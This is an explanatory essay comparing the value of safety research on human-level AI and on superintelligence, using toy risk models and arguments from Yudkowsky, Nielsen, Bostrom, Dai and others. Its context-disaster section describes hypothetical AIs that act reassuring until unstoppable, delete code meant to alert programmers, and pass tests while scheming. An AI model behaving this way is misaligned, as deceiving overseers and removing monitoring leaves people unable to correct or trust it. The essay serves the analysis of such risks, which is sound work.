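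Having two routes makes success more likely, but the gain is smaller if both can fail for the same reason. Suppose present methods have a 30% chance of working on superintelligence, and human-level AIs have a 40% chance of inventing a method that does. If these chances are independent, at least one route succeeds 58% of the time. But both may require people, or AIs they trust, to recognise a method that works. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that anyone can do this, and both routes fail without it. If the routes are otherwise independent and their individual chances are still 30% and 40%, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 46%.

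### From superintelligence down to human level

Transfer in the other direction seems easier. A method that stops a superintelligence from deceiving people should also stop a weaker AI, which would be worse at finding ways around it. So working directly on superintelligence might reduce r1 as well as r2.

But the method has to exist before human-level AI does. Suppose r1 is 10%, and half of it comes from misaligned AIs that the method would make safe. If the method has a 20% chance of arriving in time, working on the method lowers r1 by one point on average. In the earlier example with r2 at 20%, this raises the share of the benefit that stage-one work has to match from 50% to about 61%. If that chance were 60%, the reduction would be three points and the required share would be about 82%. Those who expect quick success in aligning superintelligence have a much stronger case for working on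 it directly, because they can expect to solve most of the earlier problem too.

The method might also have drawbacks that developers would not accept in a human-level AI. A company might agree to run a superintelligence at a fifth of its possible speed because the danger was obvious, but refuse to do the same with a human-level AI that seemed to be under control. The method might also suit only a kind of AI that nobody has built. A theory of how to design a safe superintelligence from scratch would not help much if the first human-level systems were large language models.

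Some methods might even depend on the AI being superintelligent. One example is building an AI that always tries to do what its users would want if they had thought carefully about the matter. A superintelligence might work this out reliably, but a human-level AI with the same aim could misjudge its users and do serious harm, particularly if thousands of copies made the same mistake.

Even if an AI is aligned, at any level, people could still misuse it if it is obedient. Operators also make mistakes, as Anthropic's misconfigured tests showed in 2026. An aligned AI might notice some mistakes and stop to ask, but not if the operators have given it false information about its situation. Preventing misuse and operator error requires access controls, good security and competent institutions, and much of that work will be specific to the systems in use at the time.

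### Safe with unlimited power

Yudkowsky has proposed a test for whether a design is safe only because the AI is weak. In an article for the reference website Arbital, he asks developers to imagine that their AI suddenly knows everything and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If the result would be a disaster, only the AI's ignorance or lack of power was preventing it. He would treat this as a flaw in the design, even if the actual AI was nowhere near that powerful.

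Many ordinary safety measures fail this test. An AI that behaves well because people are watching it would misbehave once they couldn't stop it. AI control also fails, because it is a way of using AIs that might be hostile. The test can show, before anyone builds a superintelligence, that a method for human-level AI won't carry over.

A safety measure can be useful even if it fails the test of whether it would work against an AI with unlimited power. A bank limits how much each employee can withdraw, which is sensible even though the limit wouldn't stop an employee with unlimited power. Similar limits could prevent a catastrophe during the few years in which AIs are about as capable as people, but failing the test is a good reason not to rely on them for longer.

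A design could also pass the test and still be unsafe at human level. An AI that never knowingly harms anyone would be harmless if it knew everything, but with ordinary knowledge it could cause a disaster by mistake. The test mainly concerns what an AI would do if nothing held it back, so developers would have to deal with the AI's errors separately.

Yudkowsky has also described a less ambitious target, task-directed AI. It would carry out a series of tasks that people gave it, each of which it could finish with limited effort and resources. People might ask it to design a drug for a particular disease, but not to make everyone as healthy as possible, because that goal would always leave more to do. They could question it about its plan before letting it proceed. Yudkowsky contrasts this with an AI that pursues open-ended goals on its own judgement.

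A task-directed AI would need to keep its side effects small, use no more effort than a task required, and let people correct it, but it would not need a complete understanding of human values. These properties would be useful in both human-level AI and superintelligence, so research on them is more likely than most safety research to carry over in either direction. In principle, such an AI could pass Yudkowsky's test, because unlimited power would not give it a reason to do more than the task.

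Task-directed AI would not solve the problem of misuse, because people would still choose the tasks. Yudkowsky recognises this, and thinks that such power might tempt the operators. Task-directed AI also fits badly with a full handoff, in which people hand over alignment research and strategy for months, because the AIs would have to decide for themselves what this very broad job required. A developer could still use task-directed AIs for narrower research, but would then need enough people to set the tasks and judge the results.

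Yudkowsky recommends thinking about fully independent AI first, even if developers will probably build something more limited. Starting with the harder case should produce a more complete list of problems, and researchers can then check which become easier when the AI has only limited tasks. Work on superintelligence could therefore help with human-level AI by identifying problems to look for, even before it solves any of them.

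### Problems that come too early

People who expect to align superintelligence might hope to leave the world's other problems to it. The philosophers Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider this strategy in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect that once AI can replace human researchers, the world may go through a century of technological progress in a decade or less. They think this could happen even if AI did not speed up its own development and companies stopped adding computing power.

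Such rapid progress could bring new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that use AI to stay in power, and a race to claim resources in space. People might also have to decide how to treat digital minds that could deserve moral consideration. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that we can leave some of these problems to an aligned superintelligence, but not those that arrive before it does or require decisions before it can help.

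A weapon designed with human-level AI and a seizure of power by a small group are both problems that come too early. If the group already controlled the government and the AI companies when superintelligence arrived, an aligned superintelligence might obey it. But people could probably wait for better advice before writing detailed rules for settling distant parts of space, as long as nobody made an irreversible claim in the meantime.

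Some agreements may also be easier to reach early. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the leading power could promise to share the benefits of advanced AI with those behind it. They argue that 80% of an enormous amount of wealth would be much better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. A country that already had 80% would gain little from the rest but lose a great deal by ending up with nothing. A country that had already won the race would have less reason to accept such a deal. The leader would also have to convince others that it would keep its promise, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider very difficult.

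They recommend preparing for these problems now and making sure that decision-makers can get good advice from superintelligence and actually use it. The value of this preparation depends on whether the world survives the arrival of superintelligence. If r2 is 80%, preparing for problems that matter only afterwards is worth a quarter as much as if r2 were 20%.

Safe human-level AI could reduce the number of problems that arise before AI can help with them. If it arrived two years before superintelligence, governments would have two years of expert help with new weapons, threats to democracy and international agreements. An aligned superintelligence would arrive too late to provide that help, however good its advice.

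## Dangers nobody has thought of yet

An unknown danger is an as yet unidentified way for AI to cause a catastrophe. Such dangers are part of r1 and r2 too, but researchers can't set up a project to fix one, as they can for scheming, slop or misuse. There may be more of them with superintelligence than with human-level AI, because a more capable system can do more things and people have less chance to learn from its mistakes.

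### Good behaviour in a new context

Developers usually judge an AI by how it behaves while still weak. In Arbital's *Context disaster*, Yudkowsky compares this to drawing balls from a barrel. Enough random draws show what the next ball from that barrel is likely to be, but they are no guarantee of what a different barrel contains. A context disaster happens when an AI that did good while weak does harm once it becomes smarter or gains new powers.

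His deliberately simple example is an AI that learns to make people smile. At first it can do this only by being useful. Later it gets robots and discovers tickling, so the programmers change its goal to rule that out. Once it understands people better, it realises that heroin would make them extremely happy, as it defines happiness. But it remembers the last correction, so it leaves heroin alone and behaves as reassuringly as it can until nobody can stop it. The AI makes decisions the same way throughout, but its situation changes.

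Yudkowsky thinks the most obvious cause of such disasters is that a smarter AI has more options. Let U be the score the AI tries to maximise and V the value of the outcome to people. The option with the highest U may also have a high V when there are only a few options, but when there are many, it may lead to an outcome so bad that people would have been better off without the AI. More options also make U overrate the top one by more, for the same reason that the best of about 150 automated alignment methods probably looked better than it was. If all the options are equally good and U's errors have a standard deviation of five points, U overrates the top one by about 8 points on average with ten options, and by about 24 with a million.

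Deception is another cause, as in the heroin example. An AI may also contain a part that works well until it has to handle harder problems. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that makes sensible decisions while it considers only ordinary possibilities. A smarter version considers much larger universes in which its choices might have enormous effects, and tiny probabilities of those effects come to dominate its decisions. In another example, programmers install code that suspends the AI and alerts them when it has a certain kind of bad thought. The code works in every test until a more advanced version of the AI realizes that the code can only interfere with its goals and deletes it.

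Some of these examples assume designs quite unlike today's language models. They are still useful because they show how a flaw could go undetected in every test of a weaker system.

The academic John Danaher thought rigorous testing in a confined environment should reveal whether an AI is friendly before anyone releases it. Yudkowsky answers that the fastest project may not test carefully, or may lower its standards if no AI passes. Even careful tests of behaviour reveal little about an AI that knows what its testers want to see. Suppose a stranger promises you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion from you. Asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday won't show whether he is honest, because a con man would hand them over too.

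Danaher objected that, on this view, no amount of evidence could rule out a treacherous AI. Yudkowsky replied that the evidence has to come from somewhere other than outward behaviour, such as a permanent record of the AI's thoughts that would show its first intention to hide them. This is a good reply, but it makes it more worrying that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessors'.

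### Dangers that lie in the knowledge itself

A superintelligence might also be dangerous because of what people could learn from it. Michael Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, illustrates this danger with Castle Bravo, a 1954 American test of a thermonuclear bomb. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would be inert. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation. Nielsen calls such dangers "latent in nature" and points out that outstanding scientists can miss them.

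Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that any deep understanding of the world is useful for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics made semiconductors and much of modern medicine possible, but it also led to nuclear weapons. If superintelligence made science ten or a hundred times faster, people would discover new threats faster too. Nielsen worries most about what he calls a recipe for ruin, a cheap and simple technology that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but he observes that an atomic bomb would once have seemed just as unlikely, since it can work by bringing together two lumps of material that are harmless apart.

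Alignment wouldn't remove this danger. An obedient superintelligence could help a doomsday cult, and if one company's AI refused, somebody could build or modify another that wouldn't. Nielsen compares aligning a powerful AI to making matches safe. People protect themselves from fire mainly through building materials, fire codes and alarms rather than safer matches. The United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on this protection by 2014. He regards a rogue AI as a special case of a wider problem, which is destructive power that nobody can defend against.

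In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) considers the best objection to be that people usually deal with new dangers as they arise, as they did when they agreed to protect the ozone layer. He accepts that this often works, but only if the dangers appear slowly enough for institutions to respond. One answer is Barak's hope that aligned AIs will usually find such technologies first. An aligned AI might also refuse to develop a technology it expected to be disastrous. But one recipe for ruin would be enough to cause a catastrophe, so almost every developer would have to be equally careful.

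Nielsen admits that his belief in such recipes rests largely on intuition, and suspects that physicists and chemists share it more often than economists do. His argument shows that a complete solution to alignment could leave much of r2 in place, but because it relies on this intuition, it doesn't establish that r2 is high. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that some of these dangers could also arrive before superintelligence.

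### Finding a danger before it strikes

People often discover a danger through an accident and then fix it. Castle Bravo was a disaster, but the bomb designers survived and learned about lithium. In 1946 physicists had to consider whether a thermonuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life. They could not have learned from that accident afterward, so they had to settle the question by calculation, and fortunately they got it right.

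More recently, biologists did something similar with mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of the normal ones. Some scientists think immune systems might fail to recognise them. Several researchers who had been working towards mirror life publicly explained the danger and stopped.

In both cases somebody thought of the danger first, and scientists knew enough to assess it. But people may be unable to foresee or assess the dangers of superintelligence. Nielsen points out that if people can describe a path to disaster today, it doesn't take a superhuman mind to find it. Existing lists of dangers therefore probably leave out many that only a superintelligence could discover. This also makes his claim hard to test, because nobody could give a sceptic an example.

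It is also unclear how hard people are looking for new dangers. A commenter on *AGI Ruin* took Yudkowsky's main complaint to be that nobody else was finding any to add to his list. Either the list is nearly complete or too few people are trying to extend it.

Two teams could estimate how many dangers there are, including those nobody has thought of, by drawing up lists separately. If each team lists 12 dangers and 8 appear on both lists, each has found two-thirds of what the other found, which suggests a total of about 18. This is probably an underestimate, because AI researchers read the same essays and tend to miss the same things.

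### A model of many unknown dangers

Suppose AI at a given level poses n independent dangers. Each is fatal with probability h unless people find it first, and they find a fraction f of the dangers in time. The chance of surviving that level is then

(1 − h(1 − f))^n.

With some invented numbers, the result is:

| | Human-level AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dangers (n) | 10 | 30 |
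| Chance that a missed danger is fatal (h) | 5% | 5% |
| Share found in time (f) | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of survival | 90.4% | 29.4% |

The chance of surviving both levels is 26.6%. Superintelligence is more dangerous here because it has three times as many dangers and because people are less likely to find each one. The second reason matters slightly more. The chance of surviving superintelligence would be 74.0% if people still found 80% of its 30 dangers, and 66.5% if it had only 10 dangers but people found 20% of them.

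Safety work could remove a single danger or improve the search for all of them:

| Improvement | Gain in overall survival |
|---|---|
| Remove one danger from human-level AI | 0.3 points |
| Raise the share found at human level from 80% to 90% | 1.4 points |
| Remove one danger from superintelligence | 1.1 points |
| Raise the share found for superintelligence from 20% to 30% | 4.5 points |

So in this model, a better way of finding dangers does more good than removing any single danger, partly because finding another 10% of 30 dangers means finding three more. If the better search cost more than about four times as much as removing one danger, removing dangers one by one would be better value, but people can only remove dangers they already know about.

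The result can reverse if several dangers share a cause. Suppose the 30 dangers of superintelligence come from six independent flaws, and people who find a flaw in time can remove all the dangers it causes. If each flaw has the same 5% chance of being fatal when missed, the chance of surviving superintelligence rises to 78.3%. Removing one flaw then adds 2.9 percentage points to overall survival, while raising the share of flaws found from 20% to 30% adds 2.2. The two gains are about equal when there are eight flaws. If most dangers have a few deep causes, such as AIs acquiring goals that nobody intended, research into those causes could be worth more than a wider search.

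Shared blind spots have the opposite effect. Suppose the 30 dangers are independent, but there is a 25% chance that people's search methods work on superintelligence and find 80% of the dangers, and a 75% chance that they find none. On average people still find 20%, but the overall chance of survival is 31.3%. Raising the chance that the methods work to 37.5% brings the average found to 30% and adds 5.9 percentage points to survival, while removing a single danger adds only 0.9.

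### What many unknowns mean for the choice

In the model, removing one danger from superintelligence is worth about four times as much as removing one from human-level AI, which seems to favour working on superintelligence. But nobody knows how superintelligences will work, so people might spend years on a problem that real ones turn out not to have. If work on human-level AI always removes a real danger, work on superintelligence that takes the same resources has to do so at least 24% of the time to be as valuable. Someone who thinks people will find only a fifth of superintelligence's dangers should be unsure that this work can succeed that often.

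This is a good reason to study human-level systems, or to wait until the design of more capable ones is clearer. Studying human-level systems might also help us find superintelligence's dangers. Raising the share of these dangers we find from 20% to 22.6% would do as much good as removing one of them. If human-level AIs joined the search and raised the share to 50%, overall survival would rise from 26.6% to 42.3%.

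But context disasters limit how much people can learn this way, because some dangers will not appear in the weaker systems. AIs that learned from human writing may also have many of our blind spots. Waiting is useful only if people learn how superintelligence will work long enough before somebody builds it.

General safeguards partly avoid the problem of choosing which dangers to work on. An AI that keeps its side effects small and lets people correct it may be safer even when nobody knows what could go wrong. In the model, such safeguards lower the chance that a missed danger is fatal. Lowering that chance from 5% to 4% for superintelligence alone would add 7.5 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, more than any improvement in the table. But a superintelligence might find a way around the safeguards, and that could itself be one of the unknown dangers.

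### Arguments nobody has thought of

People may also have overlooked an argument that would change their priorities. In his 2014 talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Nick Bostrom calls such an argument a crucial consideration. He imagines a hiker who carefully adjusts his course and the amount of water he carries, then notices that the magnet in his compass has come loose. This undermines all his earlier reasoning about which way to go.

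Several such considerations can support opposite conclusions. In one of Bostrom's examples, the benefits of nanotechnology are a reason to fund it, but it could also produce terrible weapons. If somebody will develop it anyway, responsible people had better do so first. But if they are already ahead, more money only shortens the time to prepare. Serious preparation may begin only once a large project is under way, however, which is a reason to start early. It might also be best to build superintelligence before nanotechnology, since superintelligence could remove the danger from nanotechnology but not the other way round. Bostrom sees no clear reason to think the argument ends there.

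The result of the two-stage calculation reversed in a similar way. Work on superintelligence was worth much more than work on human-level AI, but it was worth less when the chance that superintelligence ever arrives was lower.

Bostrom thinks such reversals are especially likely for people who try to do the most good over the whole future. Billions of people have tried to live a good life and learned from the results, but nobody has comparable experience of steering a civilisation.

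He offers only partial remedies. He suggests that people avoid hasty actions, particularly irreversible ones, and fund more analysis. They should change their estimates less than a striking new argument seems to require, because another may follow, and improve civilisation's ability to think through such questions. This advice favours keeping options open, and building superintelligence could close more of them than anything else people might do, but it doesn't settle which kind of AI to work on.

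### Whether anyone can judge an intervention

Wei Dai, who has long written about AI risk, asked online what other crucial considerations people were missing. Anthony DiGiovanni replied that if we take missing considerations seriously, we should regard ourselves as clueless about whether any work on AI risk does more good than harm.

*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) makes the argument in three steps. To prefer one action to another for everyone's sake, we must expect that an ideal reasoner with our evidence would find its total consequences better. If we understand those consequences too poorly, we can't say what such a reasoner would conclude. Our understanding is that poor, because the consequences extend across the whole future and we haven't thought of many of them.

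DiGiovanni has illustrated this with AI control. Suppose control research makes it two percentage points less likely that rogue AIs shape the long-term future, and one point more likely that benevolent people do. The other point goes to the probability of futures worth about nothing. If the rogue AIs' future is worth 0.7 on some scale, the research does good if the people's future is worth 2, but harm if it is worth only 0.2. DiGiovanni calls his estimates wild guesses, and thinks any single set of numbers would be arbitrary. He would therefore call one action better than another only if it had the better expected outcome under every reasonable set of numbers.

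That rule is very demanding, since one unusual but reasonable set of numbers can block a conclusion. Critics say unforeseen good and bad consequences should cancel out on average. DiGiovanni answers that we learn something from each new discovery about what else we may be missing, so we have no reason to treat the two sides as exactly balanced. A commenter replies that we should then correct our estimates in the direction the evidence supports. DiGiovanni thinks different pieces of evidence support corrections in different directions, and nobody can say what the overall correction should be.

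West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, suggests that we overlook consequences because we haven't had time to work out what follows from what we already know. He argues that people can estimate how much they are missing and keep thinking until that amount is small enough. This account fits some dangers better than others. More thought might have exposed a flaw in a plan, but the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb also didn't know that lithium-7 would add to its yield.

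The dispute remains open. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that a contest for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument attracted 76 essays. According to *Results*, the essays did not significantly change the minds of the three judges, including DiGiovanni, and the judges withheld the top prize of up to $50,000.

Even if DiGiovanni is right, his argument doesn't favour work on human-level AI over work on superintelligence, because it applies to both. Other reasons to act also remain, such as honesty and compassion. Someone who mainly wants to protect people alive today has far fewer consequences to consider, and can still judge which work is more likely to keep those people safe.

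Dai, though unsure, agreed with the general direction of DiGiovanni's argument but not with all of it. He thought humanity clearly shouldn't attempt the transition to advanced AI now. Stopping AI development seemed to him the option least vulnerable to considerations people have missed, because it changes the world least and so has the most predictable effects. People could then look patiently for those considerations and go ahead only once they seemed to have found the most important ones. He also worries that ordinary safety work, by fixing the problems leaders can see, may encourage them to deploy AI while less visible problems remain, as *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* explains.

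Dai's case for stopping is plausible, because a world without more powerful AI would resemble one that people already know. But a halt could also bring surprises, particularly if it lasted for decades or drove development into secrecy. His plan also requires a way to know when the search for crucial considerations has gone far enough. Twenty years without finding a new one would be encouraging, but it might only mean that people had been looking in the wrong places.

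## Timing, neglect and side effects of the work

The same safety project can be worth a great deal in one year and very little in another. As advanced AI gets closer, researchers learn more about the systems they have to make safe, but they have less time to use what they learn.

### When each kind of work pays

Ord (2014) argues in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that research on a specific danger is usually worth more when the danger is near. He calls the problem with starting early "nearsightedness". Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safe may later learn that another danger was more serious, or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway.

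Other work is worth more the earlier people do it. Training researchers, raising money and correcting a field's direction have benefits that last or build up, and Ord thought an early hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in sequence. If a theory of superintelligence needs ten steps and each takes at least six months, it will take at least five years however many people work on it. Ord was least certain about this last point, since examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

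He guessed that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He made an exception for early research that showed whether a risk was real or made the subject respectable.

Ord's advice assumed that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert now expects it in 2050, so most of the advice still works for anyone who trusts that date, but not for people who expect human-level AI within a few years. If safety resources grow by 20% a year, a contribution made now is worth 1.4 times as much after two years and 38 times as much after twenty.

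Nearsightedness is also a bigger problem for work on superintelligence than for work on human-level AI, because nobody yet knows how superintelligence will be designed. But there may be no time to wait for a clearer view. If superintelligence arrives less than a year after human-level AI, research that takes humans five years of sequential work has to start before human-level AI arrives, even though it's the research most likely to have the wrong target.

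### Early and late scenarios

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives another reason to do direct research early. Nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, and if it arrives soon, only the people already working on safety can help. Their work will then be a large share of the total effort, whereas a later arrival would give many others time to contribute.

He assumes that each doubling of effort raises the chance of solving the problem by the same amount, which seems reasonable when nobody knows how hard the problem is. An extra year of work then does ten times as much good when added to 100 years of work as when added to 1,000. The value of work aimed at early arrival, divided by the value of work aimed at late arrival, is

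(p_soon / p_late) × (n_soon / n_late) × (r_late / r_soon),

where p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total effort the problem will receive before the deadline.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group, for estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which makes work aimed at early arrival about three times as valuable. In another model, work done now attracts more work later, and the value of working on each problem depends on how much work it has already received. That model makes work aimed at late arrival about one and a half times as valuable. The individual estimates varied enormously. In the first model, using everyone's lowest figures gives a ratio of 0.12, and using the highest gives 153.

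He used "soon" to mean before about 2035 and "late" to mean the five decades after that. If someone now thinks the two are equally likely and keeps the other medians, early arrival comes out ahead in both models, by 15 to 1 in one and 3 to 1 in the other. It stays ahead in both as long as its probability is above 25%.

This doesn't yet compare human-level AI with superintelligence, because Cotton-Barratt's scenarios are alternatives, whereas the two levels of AI would come one after the other. The Global Priorities Project, with which he was affiliated, proposed a fuller model in an abstract on the Future of Life Institute's website. The model would have accounted for when human-level AI arrives, what design produces it, and whether something more capable quickly supersedes it. The abstract contains no results, but Cotton-Barratt's assumption about effort can be extended to the two levels.

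Suppose people will spend 5,000 researcher-years on each problem before human-level AI arrives, and AIs will then do the equivalent of 50,000 more on superintelligence. An extra researcher-year now would increase the total effort on human-level AI by 1/5,000, but the total effort on superintelligence by only 1/55,000. If each doubling of effort is worth the same for both problems, the extra year does 11 times as much good when spent on human-level AI.

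But the AIs' 50,000 years of research might be slop. An extra year of human research would then add one part in 5,000 to the useful effort on superintelligence, the same as for human-level AI. If slop and good research are equally likely, the advantage of working on human-level AI falls from a factor of 11 to about 1.8, which a larger stage-two risk could easily outweigh. Even people who are fairly hopeful about automated research therefore have good reason to fund some human research on superintelligence, in case the automated research turns out to be slop.

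A newer analysis, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), considers which arrival date people should plan for by comparing worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future it saves is better, and Forethought estimates that this future is 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world. It still advises experienced researchers who can start at once to plan for the shorter end of a range of two to ten years if they can reduce takeover risk by 1.5 percentage points on a short timeline but by only one point in the 2035 world. It advises funders to plan for the longer end, because large sums are hard to spend well in a hurry. Forethought presents the analysis as a rough note and says it might have reached a different ranking on another day.

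### Working on the real system

Safety research may also speed up once the system exists. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a "safety windfall" then, because researchers can examine the actual AI, test it in confinement and use it to help with the work. In his model, progress is very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then roughly back to its earlier pace for several years. It eventually becomes very slow because the remaining problems are the hardest.

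If Bostrom is right, a short pause once the system exists could be worth more than a long delay beforehand. Suppose the risk starts at 50%, and research reduces it by 5% of its current value each year before the system exists, but by half in the first year afterwards. Five extra years beforehand would lower the risk to 39%, while one year with the finished system would lower it to 25%. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until the system exists and then be prepared to slow down.

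The advice to hurry depends on whose interests count. The calculations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cover only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average and might live 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing. On those figures, launching superintelligence immediately would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%. In the forum version of the paper, Bostrom says he had also planned to ask which timing minimises existential risk, but left that for future work.

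The windfall is an assumption, though a plausible one. Researchers will probably learn a lot from the real system, but they may learn less if it is trying to mislead them. When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe, but a scheming AI that recognised the tests would pass nearly all of them.

Researchers will have near-final versions of human-level AI before they have near-final versions of superintelligence, and they may already have systems similar to human-level AI, so safety research on it should soon become much more productive. Research on superintelligence will get a similar boost later, but only if the developer pauses to do the research. Someone who doubts that developers will pause should therefore give more weight to research on superintelligence that people can do now.

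### What would happen anyway

One risk of nearsightedness is doing work that somebody else would have done. This is a particular concern for human-level AI, because companies have commercial reasons to make their systems reliable. Few customers will pay for an agent that deletes their files or invents its results. An outside researcher who fixes such a fault may only save the company some money.

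Companies have a much weaker commercial motive to prevent rare disasters, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and could lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Its owners can't lose more than $1 trillion, so as an investment the reduction is worth $1 billion to them. But the same reduction saves an expected eight million of the people now alive. If each life is worth $1 million, society should be willing to pay $8 trillion for it.

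Companies also have little commercial reason to fix faults that customers never notice. Customers would be satisfied with an AI that behaves well until it has a chance to scheme. Nor would they complain about alignment research that looks sound but isn't. So some of the most important work on human-level AI may be just as neglected as work on superintelligence.

Counting researchers or dollars is a poor way to find out which level is more neglected, because many projects apply to both. Resolution's $160 million grant is clearly for superintelligence, and most AI control research concerns systems near human level, but debate could count toward either. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested worked on small present-day models, yet the results bear on whether AIs could align their successors. A funder would learn more by asking what each project would be worth if superintelligence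 never came, and what it would be worth if human-level AI were already safe.

Forethought expects skilled people to be in shorter supply than money if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027. A problem might then have plenty of funding but still be neglected because too few skilled people are working on it.

### Solving the problems leaders can see

Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that successful safety work can also be harmful, because it can lead companies to deploy their systems sooner. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and governments can understand it, and he expects them to hold back an AI while such a problem is obviously unsolved. Solving it would bring deployment forward and leave less time for the problems they don't understand. Dai therefore thinks that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

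His conclusion depends on leaders waiting. Suppose a special effort would solve a visible problem in three years instead of five. Researchers also have a 10% chance each year of solving a hidden problem, which is certain to cause a catastrophe if it is still unsolved at deployment. If leaders wait only until the visible problem is solved and then deploy, the special effort lowers the chance of survival from 41% to 27%.

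Now suppose leaders would lose patience after four years, and the visible problem, if still unsolved, would cause a catastrophe half the time. The chance of survival is then 17% without the special effort, because both problems can be fatal, and still 27% with it. On these numbers, the effort does harm overall only if leaders are more than about 42% likely to wait.

Several commenters on Dai's argument doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Another thought that people can be very good at overlooking obvious problems when they have an incentive to. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, which is evidence against their view, but the pause lasted only two weeks.

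Dai also considers a reply by Paul Christiano, who defended work on aligning current models as a step towards scalable methods. On this view, people have to solve some visible problems before they can make progress on the hidden ones. Dai answers that researchers should still ask whether even less visible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. One commenter went further and worried that fixes for visible problems make the hidden ones worse. The commenter's main example was training AIs on human ratings, which can teach an AI to seem right rather than be right.

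Problems with human-level AI aren't always visible to leaders. Plausible but wrong research, for example, is hard for them to see almost by definition. Some of Dai's examples in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, such as the difficulty of winning an AI race while taking safety seriously, don't belong to either human-level AI or superintelligence. He thinks future AI advisers might understand such problems even if today's leaders don't. That would be a benefit of trustworthy human-level AI, if leaders listened to it.

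His argument is therefore a reason to be wary of polishing the behaviour of present systems, but it doesn't support neglecting human-level AI as a whole. It also implies that researchers should be ready to move on once they have persuaded leaders that a problem is serious, because they may then do more good by looking for another that leaders have missed.

### Speeding up both kinds of research

An AI that can do safety research can probably do capabilities research too. Critics of automated alignment object that making such AIs trustworthy would speed up both, with no net benefit to safety.

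Suppose people need 10 more years to build superintelligence and 12 to make it safe, so safety would come two years late. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, superintelligence takes one year and safety takes 1.2, which shortens the delay to about ten weeks. Companies could then close the gap by halting for ten weeks, which they are much more likely to agree to than a two-year halt.

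The speed-up does harm in other ways. A law that takes two years to pass would come far too late, though it would have been in time without the speed-up. People would also have less time to check the research, notice unexpected dangers or negotiate with other countries.

AI may not speed up both kinds of research equally. In this example, safety research finishes first if AI makes it more than 12 times as fast while making capabilities research ten times as fast. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, suggests that selectively boosting beneficial uses of AI may therefore be a high-leverage strategy. But AI could easily speed up capabilities research more, because AI agents have done best on research with a clear score, and capabilities research usually has one. Making AIs better at judging research without a score would help close this gap, but that would also be useful for building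 stronger AI.

The objection applies most strongly to work that makes AIs better researchers in general. It applies much less to work on detecting sabotage or errors, since companies will probably build capable AI researchers whether or not anyone can trust them. Even so, if a lack of trust is all that stops a company from using these AIs on a large scale, a good detector could remove that obstacle.

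Faster progress may also reduce some risks. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay gives people more time for alignment but prolongs their exposure to dangers that a safe superintelligence might remove, such as engineered pandemics. Suppose those dangers carry a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year, and each year of delay removes a twentieth of the risk from superintelligence. A year's delay then reduces the total risk if the risk from superintelligence is above about 2%. Most people who work on AI safety think it is higher, so by their estimates an earlier arrival would usually increase the total risk.

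### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a more general case that safety work can do harm. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would help her to climb higher but could not stop her from falling in the end. Giving her the chalk would be wrong, because she would break a few bones now but die if she fell later. The version for AI has four premises:

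1. A safety failure will certainly happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be.
3. Safety measures mean that AI will be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make matters worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument partly as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that is hard to believe. The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure, since sterilising a scalpel doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels.

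The premise that failure is certain is very strong. A constant risk of 1% a year makes failure certain in the end. But if the risk starts at 1% and each year's risk is 5% smaller than the last, the chance that a failure ever happens is only about 18%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep improving like this, because the people who design and run the safety measures make mistakes. They also argue that near-perfect safety gets disproportionately harder to achieve, like hitting a smaller and smaller bullseye, whereas causing damage needs no precision. These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't make failure certain. An aligned superintelligence might also end the dangerous period.

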